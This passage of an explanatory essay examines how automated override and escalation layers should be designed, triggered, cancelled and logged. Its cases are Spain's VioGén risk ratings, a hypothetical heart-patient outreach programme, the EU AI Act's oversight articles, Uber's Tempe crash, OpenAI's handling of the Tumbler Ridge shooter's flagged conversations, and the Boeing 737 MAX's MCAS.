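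The ratings could still have been informative despite those 55 deaths, because most women in the system have a low rating. El País' *Dos agresores reincidentes en los 13 asesinatos de 2026* (2026) reports 87,937 cases at low risk, 14,566 at medium, 933 at high and 25 at extreme, so 85 percent were low. If the proportions were similar in the years of the judicial review, a woman rated medium or above was about four times as likely to be killed as a woman with a lower rating. But more than half of the deaths were in the group with the least protection, and police cannot closely guard all of the nearly 88,000 women in it.

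VioGén-2 abolished the "negligible" level (*no apreciado*, or "not detected"). Women at that level had received the same police measures as anyone else who reports a crime, plus a review every three months and protection if they needed it, according to Spain's equality ministry (Ministerio de Igualdad). The interior ministry (Ministerio del Interior) says the label clashed with the serious attacks that sometimes followed. The lowest rating now always brings protection measures. The outreach hospital cannot remove "no action" as an option, as Spain has in effect done.

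Killings have continued under the new rules. On 24 January 2026, a man in Málaga province stabbed his former wife, Victoria H., to death. She had a low risk rating and a restraining order against him (El Español, *Málaga cierra el primer trimestre de 2026 con 5.032 mujeres protegidas*, 2026). By mid-April, 7 of the 16 women killed that year were in VioGén, compared with 15 of 58 in 2023 (El Español, *A Tulia debían llamarla cada 30 días con VioGén por su seguridad*, 2026). The higher share could mean that protection had got worse or that more women at risk were reporting, but 16 deaths are too few to tell whether either is true. Elia (2026), in *VioGén vigila 107.000 casos y arrastra fallos de protección*, counted 106,992 active cases in November and eight victims who had restraining orders when they died.

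The form may also change. In January 2026, the official in charge of VioGén told La Voz de Galicia that the ministry planned to add as indicators that year attempted strangulation, digital abuse, attacks during pregnancy and threats to kill children (*Bajo la lupa el sistema de protección VioGén, que ampliará sus indicadores*, 2026).

### When the person in danger refuses help

Tulia, a 64-year-old from Córdoba, was one of the women killed in April 2026. VioGén had rated her risk as medium, and a judge had ordered her former husband to stay 500 metres away. Police offered to escort her to a court hearing, but she declined. Her former husband killed her about an hour before the hearing began. Cuatro's *El caso de Tulia vuelve a poner en el foco la efectividad* (2026) raises the question of whether a victim should be able to overrule officers or the protocol on her own protection.

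Spain's rules let Tulia refuse protection only in part. Police may close a case at the victim's request if her refusal is voluntary, explicit and repeated, her risk rating is low or medium, and no court order is in force. They must first look into her reasons, and must also tell the judge and prosecutor. Tulia had a court order, so she could decline an escort but not end all protection.

The outreach hospital could copy this distinction. A competent patient may refuse an ambulance, but her refusal should cancel only the ambulance. The layer should keep checking her readings, and a clinician should tell her why it fired. The Ministerio del Interior similarly requires police to give each victim her risk rating and the main reasons for it. Low oxygen can leave a patient too confused to decide about an ambulance, so the clinician has to judge her competence before accepting a refusal.

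### Should front-line staff be able to cancel an override?

The argument for letting staff override a tool is that their knowledge helps them catch its mistakes. Allegheny's staff noticed that something was wrong with scores that a software fault had distorted. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) cites a study suggesting that they also reduced racial bias in the tool's recommendations by overriding them.

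In its own summary, the county credits the tool instead, citing research by Rittenhouse and colleagues in which the gap between investigation rates for Black and white children in the highest-risk reports shrank from 10.6 to 1.8 percentage points after the tool arrived. The two findings are compatible because one compares staff who have the tool with the tool alone, and the other compares them with staff alone. If both hold, staff and the tool together were fairer than either alone, which would be hard to achieve if staff had no right to disagree with the tool.

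However, a right to cancel can restore the inaction that the override was meant to correct. Cancelling also saves work. Allegheny's staff closed between a quarter and two fifths of the reports that the tool marked for investigation, while Spanish police raised at most about one rating in 20. The two jobs differ too much for a firm conclusion, but both patterns are consistent with busy people tending to choose the option with less work. Clinicians who dismiss frequent alerts may be doing the same.

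Staff can also feel pressure to let an escalation stand. Some screeners whom Kawakami and colleagues interviewed in Allegheny felt pushed to follow the tool or were reluctant to do the extra work that disagreeing required. If cancelling an escalation takes one click, staff may do it too easily, but if it takes a long form, they may let false escalations run.

The earlier example of 9,000 decisions shows roughly how accurate cancellations must be. The loose trigger produces 9 correct escalations and 180 false ones a day. Each correct one averts 100 units of harm, and each escalation imposes a burden of 1 unit. Suppose an early cancellation saves half of that burden. A clinician who cancels 80 percent of the false escalations then saves 144 × 0.5 = 72 units. If she also cancels one of the 9 correct escalations, about 100 units of harm are no longer averted. Allowing her to cancel is then worthwhile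 only if she wrongly cancels fewer than 8 percent of severe cases.

She is unlikely to manage that from a screen showing the same numbers the trigger used, but she might after talking to the patient. A sensible rule would let the on-call clinician cancel once she has spoken to the patient and recorded a reason, and would otherwise require a second clinician to agree. The ambulance should keep moving until both have agreed, because stopping it while they confer would be another form of inaction.

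A second opinion would change some decisions. *Evaluación de Riesgos en Víctimas de Violencia de Género* compared police and forensic assessments in 95 urgent domestic violence cases in Spain and found that they disagreed in 11.6 percent. Disagreement alone does not show which assessment was better.

### What the law requires

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires logging and human oversight for "high-risk" systems. These include emergency triage software and police tools that assess a person's risk of becoming a crime victim, although it is debatable whether VioGén's fixed formula counts as AI under the Act.

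- **Article 12** requires that a high-risk system can automatically record events throughout its lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor its operation. For most systems, it leaves the choice of fields to the provider.
- **Article 14** requires a design that lets human overseers understand the system's limits, resist over-reliance on it, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it in a safe state.
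- **Article 26** requires organisations that use the system to give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. They must also keep the logs under their control for at least six months.

None of these articles explicitly requires a forced escalation. The stop function in Article 14 would leave the heart patient with no contact. The right to reverse an output is more useful, because it covers replacing "no contact" with "urgent review". This right may fit less well with strict one-way authority, since an overseer who can never lower a rating cannot reverse every output. A hospital could reduce this problem by letting only a senior clinician lower ratings.

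These duties do not apply yet. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety rules.

California's SB 243 has applied since 1 January 2026 to companion chatbots, which simulate a social relationship with the user. An operator may not offer one without a protocol for preventing content about suicide or self-harm, which must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. Operators must publish the protocol's details and, from July 2027, report each year how many referrals they made. Since November 2025, New York has required companion chatbots to have a protocol for detecting and addressing suicidal thoughts.

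Under both state laws, a referral notice much like ChatGPT Health's crisis banner counts as a response. California's annual count will omit conversations in which the chatbot should have made a referral but didn't. A low count could therefore mean either that an operator's users are rarely in crisis or that its detector rarely flags them.

### A log entry for the heart patient

A useful log lets a reviewer reconstruct each link from detection to response. For the heart patient, the entry might look like this:

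| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Case and time | Patient 4471, Tuesday, 08:16 |
| Inputs as read | Oxygen 86% at 08:14 (finger sensor); 95% on Sunday; app answer at 07:55: cannot sleep lying flat; pulse missing |
| Policy version and choice | Version 4.2, run at 08:15: "no contact"; second choice: phone call |
| Trigger and rule version | Oxygen below 88% and choice short of urgent review; rule version 7, approved by the medical director |
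| Forced action | Urgent review; ambulance at 08:26 if nobody acknowledges |
| Recipients | On-call clinician paged at 08:16; backup clinician paged at 08:21 |
| Acknowledgement | Backup clinician, 08:23 |
| Human decision and reason | Override upheld at 08:28 after a phone call: breathless at rest, speaking in single words |
| Action carried out | Ambulance requested at 08:29; treatment began at 09:04 |
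| Outcome | Admitted with worsening heart failure; alive after 30 days |
| Release | Hospital doctor closed the override on Friday at 11:00 |

The entry must record the input values that the software read at the time. Values recalculated later may differ, as they did in Allegheny, where comparing the two revealed the scale of the fault. The entry should also show that the pulse was missing, because a blank that the software reads as zero or normal can hide a danger.

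The log must also keep the policy's choice after the override replaces it. Temporal's sample code keeps the language model's original verdict and reasoning in the final record, but replaces the model's confidence value with the rule's. It also skips the rules when the model has already chosen "block", so the record cannot show how often the model and the rules agree. The outreach hospital should run its trigger every time and record the result, even when the policy has already chosen urgent review.

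The clinician's reason matters because her decision may become training data. Singh and colleagues propose using logged overrides to estimate how capable each clinician is, then giving more capable clinicians' decisions more weight when training the policy. In their simulation of type 2 diabetes, this weighting beat equal weighting by 15 percentage points on a measure of how soon patients reached control. A cancellation without a reason would be hard to use for such training, because the clinician may have judged the case well or may have been busy with other pages.

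The record also needs protection after a death, when people have the most reason to change it. Under Spain's 2025 order, once police learn that a woman has been killed, local officers may not close her VioGén case or, if she has none, enter any information. VioGén's central administration handles both, and a specialist unit must file a full report.

### Logging the cases in which nothing fired

A log of overrides contains correct and false escalations but no misses. In the 9,000-case example, the loose trigger fires 189 times a day and does not fire on the other 8,811 cases, one of which is severe. Reviewers who studied only the log would not find that patient.

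If reviewers picked 100 of the 8,811 files at random each day, they would have about a 1 percent chance of including hers. They would do better to look where misses are likely. They could review every patient with an oxygen reading just above the threshold, a missing reading or a worrying answer in the app. They could also review everyone who died or went to an emergency department within a week of a decision in which the layer did not fire.

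The random sample is still necessary, because those searches reflect what the designers already suspect, and because some neglected patients recover by luck. Suppose the targeted review covers 300 files a day and reviewers sample 100 of the remaining 8,511. Each file in the random sample then stands for about 85 others, so

estimated misses = misses in the targeted files + 85 × misses in the random sample

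One severe case in the random sample raises the estimate by 85, so the hospital should pool several months of data before it draws conclusions. Reviewers should also judge each file without knowing what happened next, because knowing that a patient died makes earlier signs look more obvious than they were.

Some missed cases never appear in the log. El País reports that 1,054 of the 1,356 women killed by partners or former partners in Spain since 2003 had never filed a complaint. VioGén can rate some women without a complaint, but an audit of only its case files would miss most of these deaths. The hospital should therefore compare death records with its full list of discharged patients, including those who never switched on the sensor.

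Outside reviewers need the same access. The BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed* reports that in 2018, Spain's interior ministry did not approve Eticas's offer of a free, confidential internal audit of VioGén. Eticas instead used public records, including court data on women who had died, and interviews with survivors. To calculate how often a low rating is wrong, auditors would also need the files of women who had the same rating and came to no harm.

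## Investigations of cases in which nobody acted, or the override acted wrongly

A log like the heart patient's lets reviewers work out, after a death, which step failed. Accident investigators have done this publicly with recordings from real systems, made while someone was in danger. In Tempe, Arizona, a self-driving test car suppressed its own braking. Months before a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, OpenAI's staff saw a warning and its leaders decided not to call the police. On two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft, an automatic system acted when it should have done nothing.

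### Tempe: the car that waited

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road, away from any crosswalk. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself with an operator in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data in its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), and in the more technical *Vehicle Automation Report*.

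| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | How the software classified the woman | What the car did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | Vehicle, not in the car's path | Drove on |
| 5.2 | 45 | Unknown object, standing still | Drove on |
| 4.2 | 45 | Vehicle, standing still | Drove on |
| 3.9 | 45 | Vehicle moving along the next lane | Drove on |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 | Switched between vehicle and unknown object | Drove on |
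| 2.6 | 45 | Bicycle, standing still | Drove on |
| 2.5 | 45 | Bicycle moving along the next lane | Drove on |
| 1.5 | 44 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path | Recognised an emergency and held back its brakes |
| 0.2 | 40 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path | Sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39 | No change | Operator turned the wheel |

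The sensors detected her early, but the software took another 4.4 seconds to recognise the danger. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object with no direction of travel. It also had no provision for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. A trigger that tracked only an object's position and motion, regardless of its classification, would not have lost her path this way.

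When the software did recognise an emergency, it withheld braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber called this delay "action suppression" and had added it because the software sometimes detected hazards that did not exist, and unnecessary hard braking is also dangerous. In the 18 months before the crash, Uber's test cars had 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB does not say whether unnecessary braking contributed to any of these.

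If the car could still avoid the collision within its braking limits after the second was up, it braked as hard as those limits allowed. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed gently, but did not brake harder to reduce the force of the impact. The car therefore responded more weakly in the worse situation, which is the fault that a test with rising severity is meant to find.

Judging by the recorded speeds, that one second probably did not cause the death. The software could brake at up to 7 metres per second squared, and could increase its braking by only 5 metres per second squared each second. Within those limits, a full stop would have taken about 42 metres, roughly calculated. The car was that far from the woman about 2.2 seconds before impact, so to stop in time it would have had to start braking a full second before the software recognised the emergency.

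If the car had started braking at 1.2 seconds within the same limits, it would still have hit her at about 35 miles per hour instead of 39. If the car had also let braking force build up faster, as Uber allowed after the crash, it would have hit her at about 23, a much more survivable speed. These estimates ignore any delay in the brakes. They suggest that removing the pause would have helped little unless Uber also let the car brake more sharply, and that recognising her earlier mattered most.

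### The missing alert and the disabled brake

Uber relied mainly on the operator to handle emergencies. When the software detected an emergency and the car began to hold back its brakes, she received no alert for one second. Video shows that she had been looking down towards her phone for much of the approach. She looked up about one second before impact.

An alert at 1.2 seconds would probably have come too late. About 19 minutes before the crash, the car warned her that the automated system was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. She might have reacted faster to an urgent alarm, but a designer who relies on a person to intervene needs to allow about three seconds for the reaction, plus the time the car takes to stop.

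The Volvo had left the factory with its own collision warning and automatic emergency brake, but both switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. According to Uber and Volvo, the Volvo's radar and Uber's used the same frequencies and could have misread each other's signals, and the brake unit had no rule for choosing between braking commands from the two systems. These were real engineering problems, but the NTSB found that Uber increased the risk by removing a layer of protection to solve them.

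All four steps between a trigger and help failed in Tempe. The software misjudged the danger, its rules blocked the emergency action, the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, and the operator was not watching the road. The NTSB found that the probable cause was her failure to monitor the road, and that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. People who supervise a machine that almost always works tend to stop paying attention, and an on-call clinician would probably do the same.

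Uber stopped testing on public roads the next day and resumed in December 2018 with several changes:

- The software no longer held back its brakes in an emergency, and it braked even when it could only soften the impact.
- It kept an object's earlier positions when the classification changed.
- Volvo's warning and emergency brake stayed on. Uber moved its radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo on rules for which system's braking command took priority.

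Uber then replayed the sensor data from the crash through newer software. It reported that the car would have classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact and started braking more than 4 seconds before it. The company also told the NTSB that removing the pause had not increased false alarms. But it had resumed testing on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 miles per hour, which gives little evidence of how often the car would brake unnecessarily at 45.

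### Tumbler Ridge: a ban instead of a referral

According to *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* (Owen and Hayes, 2026), a memo to two Canadian ministers, OpenAI's automated systems flagged a ChatGPT user's conversations about gun violence several times in June 2025. Some employees wanted to alert the authorities. The company's leaders decided the conversations did not show a credible and imminent risk, so OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the police. On 10 February 2026, the user, by then 18, killed two family members at home and six people at the local secondary school, and then died by suicide.

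The software detected the problem, and its first notification reached people who could act on it. The failure was their decision not to act, which makes this case different from Tempe and the heart patient's.

A ban is a veto that stops the product from helping with an attack, but it leaves the person dangerous and alerts nobody outside the company. It can also stop the company from seeing what the user does next. Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped “sadistic” school shooter build 3D-printed weapons* (2026) reports that the user soon moved to a second account and kept discussing firearms and violence there until the month of the attack. OpenAI told the Canadian government that it found this account only after the user had been identified as the attacker. So detection worked in June but failed for most of the next eight months, and the ban may have made it harder to connect the later warnings to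 the earlier ones.

The outreach hospital would make the equivalent mistake if it closed a patient's file because she had broken the programme's rules. A severe case should stay open until a responder has dealt with the danger, whatever happens to the account.

The evidence here is weaker than in Tempe, where investigators had second-by-second data and the company took part in the inquiry. The public account of OpenAI's decision comes mainly from journalists' sources, the company's statements and people who are suing it. Families of the victims filed seven lawsuits alleging wrongful death, negligence, and aiding and abetting the shooting, according to Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits*, counts 30 new ones over the massacre in September. These are allegations,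 and a court would have to decide what OpenAI knew and whether a referral would have changed anything.

### How OpenAI changed its criteria

OpenAI had described its rule in general terms before the attack became public. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI gives us a glimpse of how it monitors for misuse*, the software flags conversations in which someone plans to harm others, and a human reviewer who sees an imminent threat can report it to the police.

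O’Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, on 26 February 2026 that the company had spent several months refining its criteria with experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement, and would refer the same account to the police if it discovered it today (BetaKit, *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police*). Sam Altman, the chief executive, later apologised publicly for not alerting the police (Engadget, *OpenAI adds stricter limits for teens asking about firearms*).

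The fullest description of the new process is OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), a post dated 28 April:

1. Automated systems flag an account or conversation.
2. A trained reviewer reads it in context, including the user's behaviour over time.
3. If there are signs of serious real-world harm, the case goes to a deeper investigation with structured criteria.
4. If the conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", the company notifies law enforcement.

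The threshold's wording has barely changed, but OpenAI now requires less evidence to meet it. The post says a case may qualify even if the user never mentions a target, a method or a time. That seems right, since people planning an attack have good reason to leave these out. But the post gives no deadline for any step, and it has nothing like the outreach hospital's rule of paging a backup after five minutes. It also does not say who makes the final decision or what happens if reviewers and managers disagree, which was the problem in June 2025.

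OpenAI's referrals appear to have risen sharply. Mint, relaying a Wall Street Journal report, puts the earlier rate at about 15 to 30 a year. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) cites an OpenAI post of 30 October that reports more than 200 in the third quarter of 2026. That pace would produce over 800 a year, roughly 27 to 53 times the earlier rate.

OpenAI reported that figure itself. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) points out that OpenAI's post does not break the figure down by place or outcome, gives no earlier quarter for comparison, and offers no way to check it. It is also unclear whether the earlier estimate counted the same kinds of case. A rise could come from looser criteria, better detection, more users, or more dangerous users.

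OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for child sexual abuse material in the first half of 2026, as well as 28 emergency requests from governments for user data, but it doesn't give the number of the company's referrals to the police over violence. OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering the second half of 2026.

Reviewing the cases that OpenAI did not refer to police would be more informative than counting those it did. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reports that Solomon asked for a similar review in March. He wanted the company to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year and decide whether to send it to Canada's national police. This would reveal some bad decisions, but not the users whom the software never flagged.

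### The case against referring more people

OpenAI's staff argued about the threshold before the attack. Mint reports that at a meeting in the summer of 2025, they went through about ten cases to settle on criteria. Investigators wanted many more referrals, while the legal team argued for more privacy. The company has said that referring too readily can also cause harm, such as distressing a young person and their family when police arrive unannounced.

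The eight deaths may make the objection look weaker than it is. Most people who write violent stories or voice violent feelings will never attack anybody. If users expect a chatbot to report them, some who are frightened by their own thoughts may stop talking about them, and so miss a conversation that might have led them to help. A police visit can also go badly wrong, especially when officers expect to find an armed person in a mental health crisis.

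Suppose, as an invented example, that 100,000 users a year write detailed violent scenes and 5 of them will go on to attack people. A strict rule refers 200 users to the police, including 1 of the 5. A looser rule refers 5,000, including 4 of the 5. The looser rule adds 4,800 police visits to reach 3 more attackers. If a visit prevents one attack in four, that is about 6,400 extra visits for each attack prevented. If each attack would kill eight people, the extra visits save lives overall only if fewer than 1 in 800 of them ends in a death. This leaves out lesser harms to the people visited.

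Nobody outside the company has the real numbers, and they could easily reverse the conclusion. The best reply to the objection is that if trained reviewers can narrow the 5,000 to 500 and still include 4 of the 5, the extra visits fall from 4,800 to 300. In the June 2025 dispute, people had already read the account, and some of them thought it dangerous. A rule that sends such disagreements to an outside specialist would add far fewer false reports than one that lowers the threshold for every automated flag.

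A company could also alert someone other than the police first. A less intrusive fallback has a lower break-even threshold, so the company could use it earlier and refer only the remaining cases to the police. OpenAI's April post describes alerts to parents of teenagers in acute distress and plans to let adults name a trusted contact. Since July 2026, parents with linked accounts also get an alert if OpenAI deactivates their teenager's account over violence. But a relative may be the wrong person to tell, as in the Tumbler Ridge attack, where the first two victims were members of the user's family.

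Some of the measures in the October post are again vetoes. ChatGPT will be able to end a chat when a user seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account if this happens repeatedly. These steps limit what the chatbot contributes to an attack, but unless somebody also reviews the case, the danger remains, as it did after the ban.

In one of the 2025 cases, a teenager in Texas asked ChatGPT to act out shootings at his school and uploaded a map of it and pictures of himself with a gun. OpenAI's leaders decided not to call the police, and employees know of no violence by him since, according to Mint. That doesn't show that the decision was right, because even if the chance of an attack had been one in ten, there would usually have been no attack. But anyone who uses Tumbler Ridge to argue for a lower threshold should also count cases like this one.

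### The 737 MAX: an override that fired on one bad sensor

The cases so far have been failures to act. The Boeing 737 MAX shows the harm an override can do when it activates wrongly and people can't easily stop it.

The aircraft's engines were larger and sat further forward than on older 737s, which changed how it handled when the nose was high. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. If a sensor showed the nose too high relative to the airflow, MCAS tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down, without a command from the pilots. It worked much like a forced escalation because it took an emergency action when the pilots had not, although it did not override a learned policy.

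The aircraft had two of these sensors, one on each side of the nose, but MCAS used only one at a time. On 29 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX took off from Jakarta with a left sensor that read about 21 degrees too high. According to the 2019 final report by Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee, MCAS pushed the nose down, the captain used a switch on his control column to bring it back up, and a few seconds later MCAS pushed it down again. This happened more than 20 times. The captain then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were too small, and the aircraft dived into the sea with 189 people on board.

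Here the detection link failed in the opposite direction, by finding a danger that did not exist. Several design choices then made the error fatal:

- **Strength.** During development, Boeing raised the limit on how far MCAS could move the tail in one activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees.
- **Repetition.** The pilots' switch stopped MCAS only temporarily. Five seconds after they released it, MCAS could fire again on the same faulty reading.
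- **Information.** Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. A warning that the two sensors disagreed did not work on this aircraft, because Boeing's software had tied it to an optional display.

Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and switch off the motor that moves the tail. In safety recommendations published in September 2019, American investigators found that Boeing's simulator tests of this assumption left out the other alarms a bad sensor sets off. On the real flight, the captain's control column shook continuously to warn of a stall, and his speed and altitude readings were wrong. A hospital would make the same mistake if it tested how quickly clinicians answer a page only when they weren't busy.

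The same sensor was already faulty the night before, when the aircraft flew to Jakarta and MCAS fired repeatedly. That crew, helped by a third pilot in the cockpit, turned off the motor and flew on to their destination. They did not mention the shaking control column or switching off the motor in the maintenance log. The mechanics and the next crew therefore did not know what had happened, which the Indonesian investigators list among the contributing factors. A record of who cancelled the override, and why, could have led the airline to ground the aircraft.

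On 10 March 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after take-off and killed 157 people. Its left sensor also gave a false high reading. This crew knew about MCAS and did switch off the motor, but this was of limited use because the aircraft was by then flying too fast for them to move the tail by hand against the force of the air. The flight data indicate that they turned the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

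The official accounts of this second crash differ on the crew's role. Ethiopia's final report, published in 2022, gives the repeated nose-down commands from MCAS as the most probable cause. American investigators agreed about MCAS but objected that the report covered the crew's actions too briefly. They argued that the crew could have recovered by following existing procedures. Both accounts can be true, because an override that crews can survive only by staying calm and recalling the right procedure will eventually activate when a crew is stressed and unsure what is wrong.

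US regulators required several changes before the aircraft returned to service in November 2020. MCAS now compares both sensors and shuts off if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more. It activates only once each time the nose rises too high, and it cannot move the tail further than the pilots can counteract with the control column.

### When one sensor should be enough

Whether an override should wait for confirmation depends on what happens if it activates wrongly. The 737 MAX case, taken alone, supports waiting, but waiting for confirmation was part of what went wrong in Tempe.

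Suppose each sensor gives a false alarm in 1 percent of safe cases and misses 1 percent of dangerous ones, and the sensors' errors are independent.

| The override fires if | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| The only sensor shows danger | 1% | 1% |
| Either of two sensors shows danger | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| Both of two sensors show danger | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| At least two of three sensors show danger | 0.03% | 0.03% |

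For the heart patient, a miss is far worse than a false alarm, so either sensor should be enough to trigger a response. For an aircraft near the ground, a false nose-down command can kill everyone on board. The aircraft can fly without MCAS, so it makes sense for MCAS to act only when both sensors agree. Three sensors reduce both misses and false alarms, but only if they don't share a fault.

Hard braking on a public road falls between these two. A needless stop can cause a collision from behind, but that is usually less deadly than hitting a pedestrian at 40 miles per hour. A designer can also choose a response between full braking and none. The car could have started to slow and sounded the alert while it checked the hazard, since both actions are easy to undo. Similarly, a hospital can phone a patient while it waits for a second oxygen reading.

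Repeated firing can also happen in medicine. If the heart patient's finger sensor breaks and keeps reading 84, the layer could send an ambulance every day. Once a clinician examines her and finds the sensor faulty, the layer should ignore that sensor until somebody replaces it, but keep its other triggers running. Turning off the whole layer would leave her without its protection, and making the clinician cancel the same alarm each morning would add to alert fatigue.

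### The rescues that nobody investigates

These investigations are very good evidence of how failures happen. Only a recording could have shown that Uber's software discarded the woman's path each time it reclassified her, or that MCAS started again five seconds after the pilots had corrected it. A trial that compared death rates would have missed both. A single investigation can also be enough to establish that a failure is possible.

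It cannot show how often an override helps, because investigators arrive after harm has happened. When an override works, the patient recovers or the car stops, and usually nobody opens a file. Consider two invented overrides:

| | Override A | Override B |
|---|---|---|
| Severe cases | 100 | 10 |
| People rescued | 90 | 0 |
| Deaths because it fired too late or not at all | 10 | 10 |
| Deaths because it fired wrongly | 2 | 2 |
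| Deaths that investigators examine | 12 | 12 |

Override A saves 90 percent of the people in danger and override B saves nobody, but both lead to the same 12 investigations. Someone who read only those files could not tell the overrides apart and might recommend switching off both.

Flight data can confirm a rescue by the F-16's automatic ground collision system, but the effect of a police referral is much harder to verify. If officers had visited the teenager in Texas and nothing had happened afterwards, outsiders could not have told whether the visit had prevented a massacre or frightened a family for no reason. More than 200 referrals in a quarter could therefore include many successes or hardly any.

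The same gap limits what designers learn about false alarms. The NTSB explains why Uber added the one-second pause but does not report how many needless stops it had prevented. On the 737 MAX, the flight before the Lion Air crash became important evidence only because the next flight killed 189 people. If the sensor had been replaced between the two flights, the near miss might have remained a vague entry in a maintenance log.

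The reviewers had to pick out the Tumbler Ridge messages from June 2025 among other disturbing conversations, most of which led to nothing. Those messages look like a clear warning with hindsight, so a fairer test would mix them with messages from users who harmed nobody, remove the names, and ask new reviewers which ones they would refer.
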